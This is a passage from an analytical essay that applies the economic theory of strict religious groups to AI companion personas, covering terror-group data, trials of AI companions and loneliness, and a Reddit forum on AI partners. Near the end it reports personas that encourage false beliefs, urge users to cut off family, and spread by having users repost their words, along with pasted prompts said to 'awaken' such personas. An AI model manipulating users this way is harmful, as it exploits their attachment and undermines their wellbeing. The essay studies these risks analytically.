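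| Group | Social services | Attacks | Deaths | Deaths per attack (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamas | Yes | 70 | 413 | 5.9 (0.87) |
| Hezbollah | Yes | 90 | 449 | 5.0 (2.82) |
| Palestinian Islamic Jihad | No | 38 | 111 | 2.9 (0.81) |
| Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine | No | 38 | 107 | 2.8 (1.03) |
| Fatah/PLO | No | 131 | 279 | 2.1 (0.48) |
| Democratic Front for the Liberation of Palestine | No | 21 | 22 | 1.0 (0.37) |

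The two groups with services killed an average of 5.4 people per attack, and the other four killed 2.3. A difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Berman and Laitin also report a figure of 0.2% after adjusting for similarities among attacks by the same group, but that adjustment is unreliable with only six groups. In separate data on suicide attacks from 1981 to 2003, the groups with services killed an average of 11.4 people per attack, and the rest killed 3.3.

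Hezbollah's average probably depends on one attack, the October 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut, which killed 241 servicemen. If that bombing is among the 90 attacks, as the large standard error suggests, the other 89 killed about 2.3 people each, no more than the average for groups without services. The bombing is still relevant because the model is partly about which groups can carry out such attacks, but the argument then relies mostly on Hamas.

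The best comparison is between Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, which shares Hamas's theology but has no network of services. Hamas's attacks killed about twice as many people, a gap of roughly two and a half standard errors, and shared beliefs can't explain that difference. Size could, but Berman and Laitin reply that Fatah should then have been deadlier than Hamas, which is a fair argument that size isn't the whole explanation. Islamic Jihad doesn't fit their model's prediction that groups with services will use suicide attacks for a larger share of their operations, because the share was 35% for both organisations. They accept that theology and indoctrination may play some part in this.

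Money is harder to dismiss as a common cause of an armed group's services and its killings. Iran spent more than $100 million a year between 1982 and 1987 on hospitals, schools, mosques and charities linked to Hezbollah, and a sponsor that generous could presumably pay for training and explosives as well. Political ambition could also lead a group to do both. *Doing Good While Killing* (2022), an analysis of a larger dataset of armed groups, concludes that they provide services to undermine the state's authority, not to bribe or isolate their supporters. A group that hopes to govern might well build schools and plan large attacks even if the schools had no effect on its fighters' loyalty. Neither explanation rules out an effect on loyalty, though, since a clinic opened to embarrass the government can still make a fighter reluctant to leave.

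The theory also requires traitors to lose access to the services. Berman and Laitin say this is hard to document because both groups like to appear open to everyone, although there is some evidence that Hezbollah favours the families of its fighters. A proper test of the theory would need records of who informed on these groups, what they were paid and how much their families had relied on the clinics, which is far more than death counts provide.

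### Refusing blood

Most harmful commitments involve no violence, and most members are never offered a bribe. Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, teach that God forbids blood transfusions. A member who accepts one without repenting can lose her place in the congregation, and other Witnesses, including relatives, may shun her.

For most of her life this rule does her little harm. Suppose that, over a lifetime, membership is worth 20 more to her than life outside, and that dying for lack of blood would be a loss of 1,000. If she thinks the chance of that is one in a hundred, the expected loss from the rule is 10, so she expects to be better off accepting it along with the friendships and the help. People accept dangerous jobs on similar terms. She may also underestimate the risk, as healthy people tend to, which makes the bundle look even better to her than it is.

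In the emergency room, she now has to weigh the 20 against a likely loss of 1,000. A member who cared only about benefits would accept the transfusion and find new friends, but some Witnesses refuse it and die. Friendship and mutual aid can explain why someone joins a group with such a rule and signs a card refusing blood, but they don't easily explain why she still follows the rule when doing so will probably kill her.

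Shunning a relative is a different sort of commitment because the harm recurs every week. A mother who refuses to call her expelled son loses him and hurts him, and she may do it partly because her friends would turn away from her if she did call. The ordinary benefits of membership could well be enough to explain her refusal, especially if she is old and everyone she knows belongs to the congregation.

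### People who can't be bought

Some anthropologists and psychologists doubt that extreme loyalty depends on benefits at all. Scott Atran, an anthropologist who has interviewed militants in several countries, argues that people will kill and die for *sacred values*, which they refuse to trade for money or other material benefits. In experiments published in 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Atran and colleagues showed Israeli settlers and Palestinians hypothetical peace deals that required them to give up something many of them held sacred, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Adding a material benefit made people with sacred values angrier and more supportive of violence. A symbolic concession from the other side softened their opposition.

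This fits poorly with the loyalty condition, under which a larger reward can never make betrayal less tempting. But an imaginary payment is easy to turn down, and someone who would reject a bribe in front of an interviewer might consider it in a police cell.

The psychologist William Swann and his colleagues study people's ties to the group itself by asking them to choose among pictures of a small circle, which stands for themselves, and a large one, which stands for their group. People who choose the picture with the small circle entirely inside the large one show what he calls *identity fusion*, a feeling of being one with the group. They are more willing than others to say they would die for it. The anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse thinks suffering together is one of the main causes of fusion. In 2011 he, Swann and colleagues surveyed 179 Libyan revolutionaries, most of whom felt fused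 with both their families and their battalions. When they had to choose between the two, 45% of the front-line fighters put the battalion first, compared with 28% of those who provided support behind the lines. The survey can't show whether combat produced the bond or whether the most devoted men had volunteered for the front.

Ordinary inducements would not get a fused member to betray the group, because that would feel like betraying himself. Berman and Laitin's account allows for such people. They cite the psychologist Ariel Merari, whose interviews with failed Palestinian suicide attackers and with attackers' families suggested that the attackers were mentally healthy and that their main motive was more likely altruism than religion. Berman and Laitin conclude that willing attackers are not especially hard to find, and that the difficulty is keeping everyone around them from talking.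 Benefits and good screening could keep those people quiet even if the attacker himself wanted nothing from the group.

Their formula also includes the satisfaction of doing one's duty. This makes the model more realistic but also harder to refute, since a large enough value for duty would explain any refusal to betray. The model therefore has to be tested on its observable parts, which are services, wages and rewards.

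If people stay committed to a group because of its benefits, larger rewards should produce more informers. If they stay because of sacred values, a larger reward should change nothing or cause offence, and informers should mostly be people who had already lost faith in the cause or quarrelled with their comrades. There is some evidence that larger rewards do produce more informers, at least in places. In the southern Philippines, the authorities used information bought with generous rewards to kill or capture members of the militant group Abu Sayyaf.

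Another test would be whether loyalty falls when a group's clinics close or equally good ones open for everybody. If the club account is right, loyalty should fall most among the families who had used the group's clinics most. If the fusion account is right, loyalty should depend on what members had been through together, and a well-paid engineer who had shared the danger should be as reliable as an unemployed man who had shared it.

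The results might differ between new and old members. Years of shared meals and help in hard times could create the feeling of oneness that Swann measures. Lim and Putnam's finding that friendships mattered only alongside a strong religious identity also suggests that friendship and identity are hard to separate. If benefits bring people in and devotion gradually becomes their reason to stay, removing the benefits would free recent recruits but do little for someone who joined twenty years ago.

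A private offer can help show whether someone follows a harmful rule for fear of losing her friends. Suppose a doctor offers a Jehovah's Witness a blood transfusion and can guarantee that nobody in her congregation will ever find out. If she accepts, that fear was probably a large part of what had held her to the rule against transfusions. If she still refuses, the fear can't be the reason, unless she doubts the guarantee.

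## What changes when an AI supplies the benefits

In every group described so far, people produced the benefits for one another, but a chatbot can provide companionship without other users' efforts. Iannaccone and the economists who followed him wrote about human groups, so applying their models to AI is inference, and the results remain untested.

### The ten hours again

In the ten-hour example, an outside hour is worth 5 to Anna, an hour in the group is worth 3, and everyone's combined efforts bring her up to 40 more. Suppose an AI persona now supplies the 40 no matter how little anyone contributes. If it demands nothing of her, Anna spends all ten hours outside and gets 50 plus the persona's 40, or 90. If it comes with a rule that cuts the value of an outside hour to 2, she does better spending all ten hours on its practices, which are worth 3 an hour. She then gets 30 plus 40, or 70,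 so the rule leaves her 20 worse off, although it made members of the human group 20 better off.

| Who produces the 40 | Each member gets, without the rule | Each member gets, with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Members only | 50 | 70 |
| Members 20, AI 20 | 70 | 70 |
| AI only | 90 | 70 |

In a mixed group, the rule benefits members only if people still produce more than half of the 40. Screening also loses its purpose, because Ben, whose outside hours are worth 9 each, could enjoy the persona without taking anything from Anna, and a company that charges a monthly fee would want him as a member.

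If a persona demands sacrifices from its users, those sacrifices must therefore serve someone else, or protect whatever the users still produce for one another. The obvious beneficiary is whoever runs the persona. But a company, unlike most religious groups, can charge a fee. If Anna would accept a loss of 20 to keep the persona, the company gains more by charging her for it than by imposing a dress code that earns nothing. By this reasoning, commercial personas should rarely demand pointless sacrifices, though they may well press for more of a user's time if the company makes money from it.

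A human leader who speaks through an AI persona may want more from users than subscription fees, such as unpaid work or obedience. A demand can also persist even if it benefits no one. For example, if a persona urges users to post its words where other people's chatbots will pick them up, copies of the persona that make this demand could come to outnumber copies that don't.

Whether Anna puts up with the demand depends on her alternatives. She gets 70 if she stays. If she leaves, she gets 50 plus whatever an undemanding rival is worth to her, so she stays only if the rival is worth less than 20. Suppose the persona can draw on a year of her conversations, and she can't take this history elsewhere. A rival without it might be worth 15, which would give her 65, so she would stay. If she could take the history with her, which depends on product design and law, the rival might be worth the full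 40, and she would leave for 90.

The same arithmetic applies to a harmful commitment that makes her 20 worse off, such as dropping an old friend. The gap in value between this persona and the best alternative limits how much harm she will accept. A technical advance that adds 30 to the value of every persona, including the undemanding ones, does not change that limit.

### Groups of any size

A human group needs members before it has much to offer. Carvalho and Sacks (2021), in *The Economics of Religious Communities*, write a member's satisfaction as

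u = π(1 − x) + θ√X

x is the share of her time that a member gives the group, π is what all her time would be worth outside it, θ is how much she values the group's benefit, and X is the total that everyone gives. One member's enjoyment doesn't reduce another's, so the benefit grows with the size of the group. The leader wants to maximize X but has to set a single minimum contribution for everyone, even though some members are more committed than others.

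An invented example shows the leader's dilemma. In a community of 100 people, let π be 100 for everyone and θ be 90 for the committed and 50 for the moderates, with X measured as a share of the community's total time. Moderates will then give at most 25% of their time. If 50 people are committed, they would give up to 41% in a club of their own, or the full time of about 20 people. The leader can get the full time of 25 people by asking everyone for a quarter, so the leader keeps the moderates. If 70 are committed, they would give up to 57%, or the full time of 40 people, so the leader gets more by driving the moderates out. If only one person is committed, that person would give less than 1% in a club of one, because such a club offers almost nothing.

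By inference, an AI changes this last result most. If a fixed benefit from a persona replaces √X, someone on her own will accept the same demands as one of the seventy. A harmful bundle then no longer needs a congregation, which should at least increase the number of such bundles.

The leader's dilemma also goes away. A human leader gives the whole congregation one set of rules, but a persona can ask a curious user for ten minutes a day and a devoted user for her savings. In a human group, moderates protect the more committed members, because a leader who wants to keep the moderates has to keep the rules mild. A devoted user talking to a persona in private doesn't have that protection.

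### Cheap monitoring

*Group Formation and the Evolution of Human Social Organization* points out that members of small groups can keep track of who contributes, while large groups find this hard. Costly demands partly make up for this, so a group with good monitoring could do without some of them. In the earlier variant of the ten-hour example, where everyone has to work for three hours, members of a strict group got 55. If the group could check that each member contributed the other seven hours, it could drop the rule about wearing a strange hat, and the working hours would keep their full value of 5. Each member would then get 64.

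*Club Mormon* (McBride, 2007) describes how the Mormon church uses an elaborate administration to monitor members and withhold the most valued benefits from the less committed. AI could give a much smaller group the same ability, which would be an improvement for a group whose only aim is to share work fairly.

A leader can use the same tools to enforce a harmful rule. *Constraints on cooperation shape hierarchical versus distributed structure in human groups* (Zefferman, 2023) models how many people one supervisor can watch. When punishment takes little effort, a hierarchy is the most efficient arrangement, and the effort of monitoring determines how many layers it needs. When punishment takes a lot of effort and monitoring takes little, it is more efficient for members to watch one another. If each supervisor can watch eight people, a hierarchy of 10,000 needs about 1,250 supervisors, with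 four ranks between the leader and the lowest members. If software lets each supervisor watch a hundred times as many people, about a dozen supervisors in a single rank are enough. This suggests that the leader of a harmful group would need fewer lieutenants, and so would have fewer people who might object, go easy on a friend or talk to a journalist.

Churches have used such tools for years. Roll Call's *Christians turn to artificial intelligence to stop porn use* (2019) describes an app from the Michigan firm Covenant Eyes that detects pornography on a user's screen and alerts the user's "allies". A lot depends on who the allies are. Gracepoint, a church that expects its staff to have an arrangement of this kind, says it discourages them from choosing their leaders as allies. But all five former members who spoke to WIRED said a church leader had monitored them, according to ChurchLeaders'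 *Porn Accountability Platform Covenant Eyes Responds To Accusations of Violating Privacy*.

Pidcock (2026), in *How much privacy should you expect at church?*, cites a YouTube account whose unnamed insiders say one Texas megachurch campus has more than 400 AI tracking cameras, including some in staff offices for "accountability". The pastor defends extensive surveillance as protection against predators, especially around children. The cameras could serve both purposes, though anonymous insiders are weak evidence for the number.

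Easy monitoring probably makes harmful bundles more likely on balance, because harmful rules are the ones people most want to evade. Yisroel broke the Sabbath in secret while nobody checked. Someone who quietly ignores a harmful rule and keeps his friends has done his own *unbundling*, which means getting the benefits without the harmful commitments. Software that reads every message would force him to obey or leave. In a dyad, the user may even report herself, since she tells the persona her doubts and the operator can read them.

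### Books and tutors for two hundred families

Isolation is expensive for a small community. A school curriculum that costs $1 million to write comes to $50 a family in a church of 20,000 families, but $5,000 a family in a sect of 200. If AI cuts the cost of writing it to $10,000, the sect pays $50 a family too.

Some AI safety researchers think this could let closed communities last for centuries. They imagine endless novels as gripping as secular bestsellers, a tutor that teaches advanced mathematics and never mentions evolution, and software that monitors everything a child sees online. The outside world might also become more frightening as AI-made media get better at capturing attention, which would give parents a sensible reason to shut that world out. And if AI did most paid work and everyone shared the proceeds, children would lose little by growing up without the credentials employers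 want. The researchers assume that people keep control of AI and that power stays widely spread.

Other researchers object that people in such a community would eventually talk to an honest chatbot that cared about their welfare, and that it would gradually change their minds. The reply is that many parents would pay for a chatbot that protected their faith and would use it to screen conversations with any others. Preventing this might require a ban, which would be hard to reconcile with letting parents homeschool. The reply seems right about parents, but nobody knows how well such screening would work once their children became curious teenagers.

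*Radicalisation* (Carvalho and Sacks, 2023) models how such communities pass on their views. The more time parents spend in a club, the more likely their child is to adopt a member's views. State schools and media pull children towards moderation. A club that drives out its moderates shrinks at first, but its children then meet only radicals inside it, and over generations it can become larger and more extreme. By inference, an AI tutor under the group's control would strengthen this process by replacing the school and its moderating influence.

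Good tutoring could also make it easier to leave a community. A tutor that taught mathematics and fluent Hebrew to secret non-believers in Israel's ultra-Orthodox sector would raise the wages they could earn outside it, even if the tutor left out evolution. Leaders who understand this may prefer a worse tutor. Cheap media and tutoring therefore make harmful bundles more likely where leaders choose what the tutor teaches, and less likely where members can choose for themselves.

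### A guru at three in the morning

A leader who spends two hours a day on 1,000 followers has about seven seconds for each. In an openly speculative piece, the psychiatrist Pollak (2026) recalls that people used to wait months in ashrams for a glimpse of their guru, and expects that they will soon have a guru's company 24 hours a day. Followers would scan a code and talk privately with a copy of the leader.

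Milder forms of this exist. Pastor Justin Lester has made an AI double of himself to advise his congregation in Vallejo when he is unavailable, according to Christianity Daily's *California Pastor Creates 24/7 Digital AI Version of Himself*. AI characters that look like religious teachers have reached audiences of millions. In *They look like religious teachers. But they’re AI*, Anis (2026) quotes Swami Sarvapriyananda, a Hindu monk who accepts that AI can help with information and training but says it "can't actually transmit spirituality".

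If the monk is right, such a double would be a weak substitute for a teacher, and followers would give up little for it. Pollak is more worried. A follower of an abusive human guru gets some rest and talks to other people in the meantime. A persona could call a follower worthless and urge a break with the family at three in the morning, when nobody else would be awake to disagree. If Yisroel's community had had its own persona, he might have taken his late-night doubts to it.

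Constant availability makes any demand harder to escape, but it doesn't create a harmful one. Lester's congregation may simply get quicker answers about the Bible. Constant availability also weakens one traditional means of control, because a leader can't ration his attention when everyone has unlimited access to an AI copy of him. An operator could restore that scarcity, however. Pollak imagines subscriptions that charge more for "deeper truth".

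### Rules that change overnight

*One Acceptable Truth or a Million Fantasies*, a blog post on club theory, argues that religious texts go mostly unedited for long periods so that opportunists can't rewrite the rules and take over what the members have built. It also warns that leaders tend to add beliefs that suit themselves when neither facts nor scripture restrain them.

The operator of a persona can rewrite its instructions or replace the underlying model in an afternoon. In February 2023, users of the companion app Replika were in crisis after their companions suddenly rejected them sexually, according to a Vice report cited in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). Pollak mentions a similar outcry when OpenAI moved ChatGPT users from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and many lost companions they had carefully cultivated. Users evidently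 had little say in either change, though neither company was trying to impose a harmful commitment.

The ten-hour example suggests how a worse operator could exploit this. On the first day, before any shared history, every persona is worth 15 to Anna. If one came with the demanding rule, she would get 45 from it and 65 from an undemanding rival, so she would refuse. But suppose the persona makes no demands for a year, and their shared history raises its value to 40. If the operator then adds the rule, Anna gets 70 by staying and 65 by leaving, so she accepts terms she would have refused at the start. Human groups can also raise their demands gradually, but they usually have to persuade many people who remember the old rules.

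An honest operator could use the same power to remove a harmful demand from every copy of the AI in a day, while a church might need a generation to drop one. Whether overnight rule changes help or harm users therefore depends on the operator, and the danger is mainly to users who can't take their history elsewhere.

### The case that AI weakens demanding groups

The bigger effect may be on human groups, which would have to compete with AI companions that are free and patient. In the original example, a strict group gives its members 70 when life outside is worth 50. If AI companionship added 25 to life outside and the group banned it, members would get 75 by leaving, and the group would collapse. The group could keep its members by lifting the ban, since they could then have AI companionship without leaving.

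*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI partners, suggests that an accommodating companion may make the give and take of human relationships feel like a burden. One participant had become less interested in talking to her boyfriend. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use to less contact with people and lower well-being over time, and warns that a widespread shift could weaken social participation. Someone who has lost patience with human relationships is unlikely to tolerate the demands of a sect, but would also have fewer friends to turn to if the companion became demanding.

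Strict groups also provide more than companionship. A chatbot can listen to Dana, the single mother in the earlier example, but it can't look after her children or pay $400 of her rent. Given Lim and Putnam's findings, it's unclear whether a chatbot can replace friends in a congregation.

A group that loses members may also become harsher, as the club in Carvalho and Sacks's model does once its leader gives up on the moderates. In the published version of their paper, Carvalho and Sacks (2021) consider this consistent with the strict sects that emerged after periods of liberalisation and growth. AI companionship could therefore leave fewer people in demanding groups but put more pressure on those who stay.

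Competition among personas is more promising. In the same model, when new leaders can enter freely and outsiders earn no more than members, a club of committed members demands a quarter of the time that a leader without rivals could extract. The seventy committed people in the earlier illustration would give 14% of their time instead of 57%. New personas cost almost nothing to create, so competition for new users should be strong. Pollak sees a market flooded with rival gurus as one of the few conceivable, though unlikely, defences against AI cults. Even such a market would do little for Anna after a year unless she could take her history to a rival.

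On balance, abundant AI companionship probably shrinks demanding human groups, with the least committed members leaving first. Such companionship helps much less once someone depends on a particular AI persona.

### Five predictions

These predictions are inferences from the models and examples above, and each could turn out to be wrong.

1. In dyads, the demands that users report should mostly bring someone money, time, data or new users. Rules that only make outside life harder, such as dress codes, should be rare in dyads and more common in followings whose members help one another. If they are equally common in both, free riding explains less about costly demands than economists think.

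2. When a service starts letting users take their history elsewhere, departures should rise more among users of demanding personas than among users of undemanding ones. An equal rise would suggest that people were leaving for some other reason, such as price.

3. Long-standing users should accept new demands that newcomers to the same persona refuse. Researchers could test this when an operator changes a product for everyone on the same day.

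4. Strict human groups that adopt cheap monitoring should relax some visible rules, such as those on dress, while fewer of their members manage to lead double lives. If the visible rules get stricter too, the leaders are not using monitoring as a substitute for costly demands.

5. Where AI companionship spreads, strict congregations should lose their least committed members first, and some should then demand more of the rest. If they shrink evenly and become milder, AI is weakening demanding groups more thoroughly than Carvalho and Sacks's model implies.

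## What AI companions give their users

In the AI version of the ten-hour example, a persona gives Anna a benefit of 40 no matter how little anyone else contributes. Experiments on real AI companions also find a benefit that doesn't depend on other members, but it is small, and most of it seems to wear off between conversations.

### Fifteen minutes of company

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues assigned people to spend fifteen minutes in one of five ways and measured their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale.

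| Fifteen minutes spent | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 (no clear change) |
| Chatting with a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Chatting with an AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with an AI they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |

The AI did about as well as the human partner, a stranger in the same study. Its effect was a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ), which researchers usually call small. The researchers excluded about half of the 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check, but the results held when they included them. People also felt less lonely after talking to the AI than they had expected, so some who would benefit may never try it.

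In a second experiment, 314 people completed a week of talking to a companion for fifteen minutes a day, while another 362 only reported how lonely they felt. Each chat lowered loneliness by 5.9 points on average, but loneliness didn't fall faster over the week among people with the companion. It fell by about 0.9 points a day for them and by 1.4 for those who only filled in the questionnaire. People who had just finished a chat were less lonely than people who hadn't had one.

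In a third experiment, with 1,381 people, De Freitas and colleagues gave the same language model three different sets of instructions. The model reduced loneliness by 8.7 points when told to act as a caring companion and by 2.1 points when told to act as a formal assistant. It had no effect on loneliness when limited to arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. People rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion and 25 with the assistant. Much of the relief therefore came from about a page of instructions, which any competitor could write.

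### Four weeks of conversation

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but so did time spent with other people. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

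The differences between the randomly assigned groups were tiny. After adjusting for time spent chatting, the researchers estimated that voice users ended the month 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than text users, on a scale from 1 to 4. People assigned personal topics ended 0.03 points lonelier than people who chose their own, though slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Heavy users ended the month lonelier and more dependent, and they saw less of other people. But participants decided how long to talk, and those having a bad month may have talked more.

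Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues at Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute ran a more informative trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They found a pattern in a language model's internal calculations that accompanies relationship-seeking behavior, such as joking, showing emotion or claiming to have had experiences. They added or subtracted this pattern in measured amounts to make five versions of the model, from cold to very warm. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

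In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because ratings had fallen for the warm versions and risen for the cold ones. Overall, people found the warm versions no more helpful.

Attachment didn't fade in the same way. People felt about 6 points sadder when conversations with the warm versions ended, and this sadness grew over the month, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. Meanwhile, they felt less and less understood. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between "liking" and "wanting", a distinction that researchers also use to explain addiction. They classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less; for another 45%, both rose. They estimate that one more person develops this split for every 23 who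 talk to a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also about emotional matters.

The moderately warm version of the test model produced the most engagement and attachment, while the warmest put some people off. On the same scale of warmth, the typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway from the unaltered test model to the moderately warm version.

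The warmth did not improve people's health. After four weeks, the warm and cold versions had the same effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) and nearly the same effect on loneliness and social ties. The estimated differences were 0.00 and 0.04 standard deviations, with margins of error narrow enough to rule out all but small differences. People felt slightly better just after talking to a warm version, but this effect also shrank over the month. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

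These results compare one kind of AI with another. Kirk and colleagues had another 1,506 people talk to the AI once and return a month later, which is closer to life without a companion. People who had emotional conversations for a month were no better off than those who had a single conversation. This comparison is weaker because the researchers didn't assign people to the two groups at random.

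*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes two other trials. In one, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with an AI companion. The human pairs had briefly met in person first, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations, so the comparison probably favoured the humans. In the other, students who used a wellness companion for six weeks improved in emotional and general wellbeing compared with students who didn't have the app.

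That app was designed to improve wellbeing, which may matter a good deal. Another review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, notes that more randomized trials have tested chatbots that deliver a set treatment, such as cognitive behavioural therapy, than open-ended companions. Good results for therapy chatbots are only weak evidence about the effects of companions.

### Why surveys of users can mislead

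*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Across the whole sample, more intensive use went with higher wellbeing. But people who used it mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing than other users, and the gap was wider among intensive users. Companion users are also hard to identify, since only 12% of respondents chose companionship as their main reason for using the service, but 51% described their relationship with a chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

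A survey like this can't show how the chatbot affected its users. Suppose 100 people are lonely and score 60 on a loneliness scale, while another 100 score 30. Eighty of the lonely people and twenty of the others start using a companion, which lowers each user's score by 5. The users now average 49 and the non-users 36, so a survey would find the users 13 points lonelier even though the companion had helped every one of them. A survey can also make companions look better than they are, because people who find a companion dull or harmful tend to stop using it, and a survey of current users misses them.

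*Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy use at the start had no clear link with later wellbeing, after adjusting for initial wellbeing and use at the time of the second survey. People who were heavy users at the second survey had lower wellbeing and spent less time with others in person. But only the second survey covered time with others, so the study couldn't show whether chatbot use had reduced it or people with less company had turned to the chatbot. The estimated loss of wellbeing through reduced contact was also very small, around 0.02 standard deviations.

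### What members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI describe

Trials recruit ordinary adults, few of whom fall in love with the software. The best source on people who do is *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), which studies a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members. It used a language model to sort 1,506 of the forum's top-ranked posts, from December 2024 to August 2025, by content. A second model agreed with the first only moderately. The percentages are shares of posts, not people, and a post that doesn't mention something usually counts as not having it. The 72% figure for single users, for example, includes everyone who didn't mention a human partner.

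In about three in five of the members' posts that explained how a relationship with an AI companion began, it began by accident, most often while the person was using a chatbot for a practical task. ChatGPT came up in 37% of all posts, and the companion app Replika in under 2%.

The benefits that posts mentioned most often were reduced loneliness (12%), support at any hour (12%) and a safe place to express feelings (10%). Six per cent reported better mental health, and 4% said the AI had helped the writer through a crisis. One member with borderline personality disorder said that she tends to read a small glance as a judgement, and that talking to her companion eases this and leaves her more energy for her human friends. Another member credited a companion with helping him drink less.

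Nearly 10% of posts described emotional dependence, 5% confusion about what was real, and 4% avoidance of human relationships. Suicidal thoughts came up in 1.7%. One member felt ashamed from the start, and "everything felt cheap" whenever a glitch reminded them that no feelings lay behind the words. Overall, the model classified 25% of posts as showing a clear net benefit and 3% as showing a clear net harm. These figures don't show how many users benefit for each one harmed, because the forum welcomes happy accounts and people who give up their companions have little reason to keep posting.

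Fellow members can show a user that thousands of other people also have relationships with AI, which a companion can't do by assuring the user that theirs is fine. This recognition is more valuable because many members hide their relationships from family and colleagues. Writers sought validation in 28% of posts and offered support to others in 19%. Members also teach one another practical skills, such as saving a description of a companion's style so that they can restore it after an update. To keep the forum a place where people talk to each other, moderators require posts outside designated threads to be at least 95% human-written. They also ban debate about whether AI is conscious, because it tends to derail other discussions.

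This recognition works much like a club good. Newcomers often say they read the forum for a long time before posting. This is harmless free riding, since reading a post takes nothing from anyone. But if everyone only read, nobody would receive replies or recognition.

### Filling a gap or crowding people out

These mixed results may mean that companions make up for company that some users lack. Zhang and colleagues found that people with smaller social circles were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which the link between companion use and higher wellbeing was strongest among very lonely people. However, if companions made up for missing friends, a small social circle should harm wellbeing less among people who use them. Zhang and colleagues looked for this effect and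 found no evidence of it.

The other reading is that companions take up time people would otherwise spend with one another. The trials are a poor test of this because they asked for so little time. Participants in the study by Fang and colleagues averaged 5.3 minutes a day, which is too little to displace much social contact. Talking to a persona for three hours every evening could displace far more. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* treats displacement as documented in some groups of users but not yet measured across the whole population.

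Heavy reliance on an AI companion doesn't prove harm. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 114 conversations donated by 110 Replika and Character.AI users, excluding pure role-play. It found behaviour related to emotional overreliance, such as leaving important judgements to the AI, in 63% of the conversations, but visible harm in only 10.5%. Some harms would not appear in transcripts, such as a friendship that lapsed without the user mentioning it.

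Both readings are probably right about different people, and perhaps about the same person at different times. A companion may fill a gap at midnight, when a user's friends are asleep, and replace a visit to them on a Saturday afternoon. Experiments better support the gap-filling account, but only for relief that lasts minutes or hours. To test displacement well, researchers could pay a random half of a group of heavy users to stop for a month and record whether they saw more of their friends than the other half did.

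### How fixed the benefit is

The experiments support the assumption that an AI can provide a benefit without any effort from other users. They give less support to the idea that this benefit is constant, since it differs between people and the appeal of a warm persona fades with use. None of these trials of open-ended companions has found a lasting gain in wellbeing, whereas Lim and Putnam found higher life satisfaction among churchgoers with close friends in their congregation.

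The ten-hour example also assumed that a year of shared history could raise a persona's value to Anna from 15 to 40. Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of shared history over four weeks by giving a random half of participants an AI that remembered earlier conversations. People noticed the memory, but it didn't make them like the AI more or improve their health. Four weeks of brief chats create much less shared history than a year of confiding in a persona, so the assumption could still hold for devoted users.

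Growing attachment could keep Anna in a bad bundle even if the benefit shrinks. Suppose the persona's value to her has fallen from 40 to 30. Under the demanding rule she gets 60 by staying and would get 65 by leaving for an undemanding rival worth 15, so she would do better to leave. But if parting from the persona would cause her distress worth 10, leaving brings her only 55, and she stays to avoid that distress. She could be getting less from the persona every month without becoming any freer to leave.

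In a following, she would also lose other members' recognition. She can open a rival app in a minute, but finding another few thousand people who will congratulate her on her engagement to a chatbot would take much longer.

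## What existing AI personas and their groups ask of people

The moderators of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI ask little of their members. In the spring of 2025, people elsewhere on Reddit began describing AI personas whose messages contained much larger requests.

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) gives the fullest account of these spiral personas. Adele Lopez, an AI researcher, had heard about users who became psychotic after long conversations with chatbots, and she wanted to know what the chatbots were doing with them. She went through hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, and a few other websites by hand, because an AI assistant might have distorted the results. She found that psychosis was "the exception, not the rule", though she thought that most of the personas still harmed their users, mainly by encouraging false beliefs. In the most extreme cases, she credits some personas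 with preventing a suicide and blames others for causing one.

### From April to August 2025

Lopez found almost no cases of this kind before January 2025 and few until the start of April, when they multiplied. The vast majority began with GPT-4o, and she mainly suspects OpenAI's 27 March update to that model. OpenAI announced ChatGPT's new ability to remember past chats on 10 April, slightly too late to explain the first wave, though many users credited that feature. The users included grandmothers, teenage boys and successful software developers. Heavy drug use, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism seemed to make a case more likely, while romantic role-play did not. Lopez had no comparison group, so these are impressions from her reading.

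Lopez describes events month by month but warns that the timing and order varied. In April, people, often with dormant Reddit accounts, became interested in ChatGPT and later reported having "awakened" it. In the few transcripts Lopez found, the user had often started by pasting in someone else's text that was meant to produce such a persona. She tried several of these on the newer GPT-5, and about half worked.

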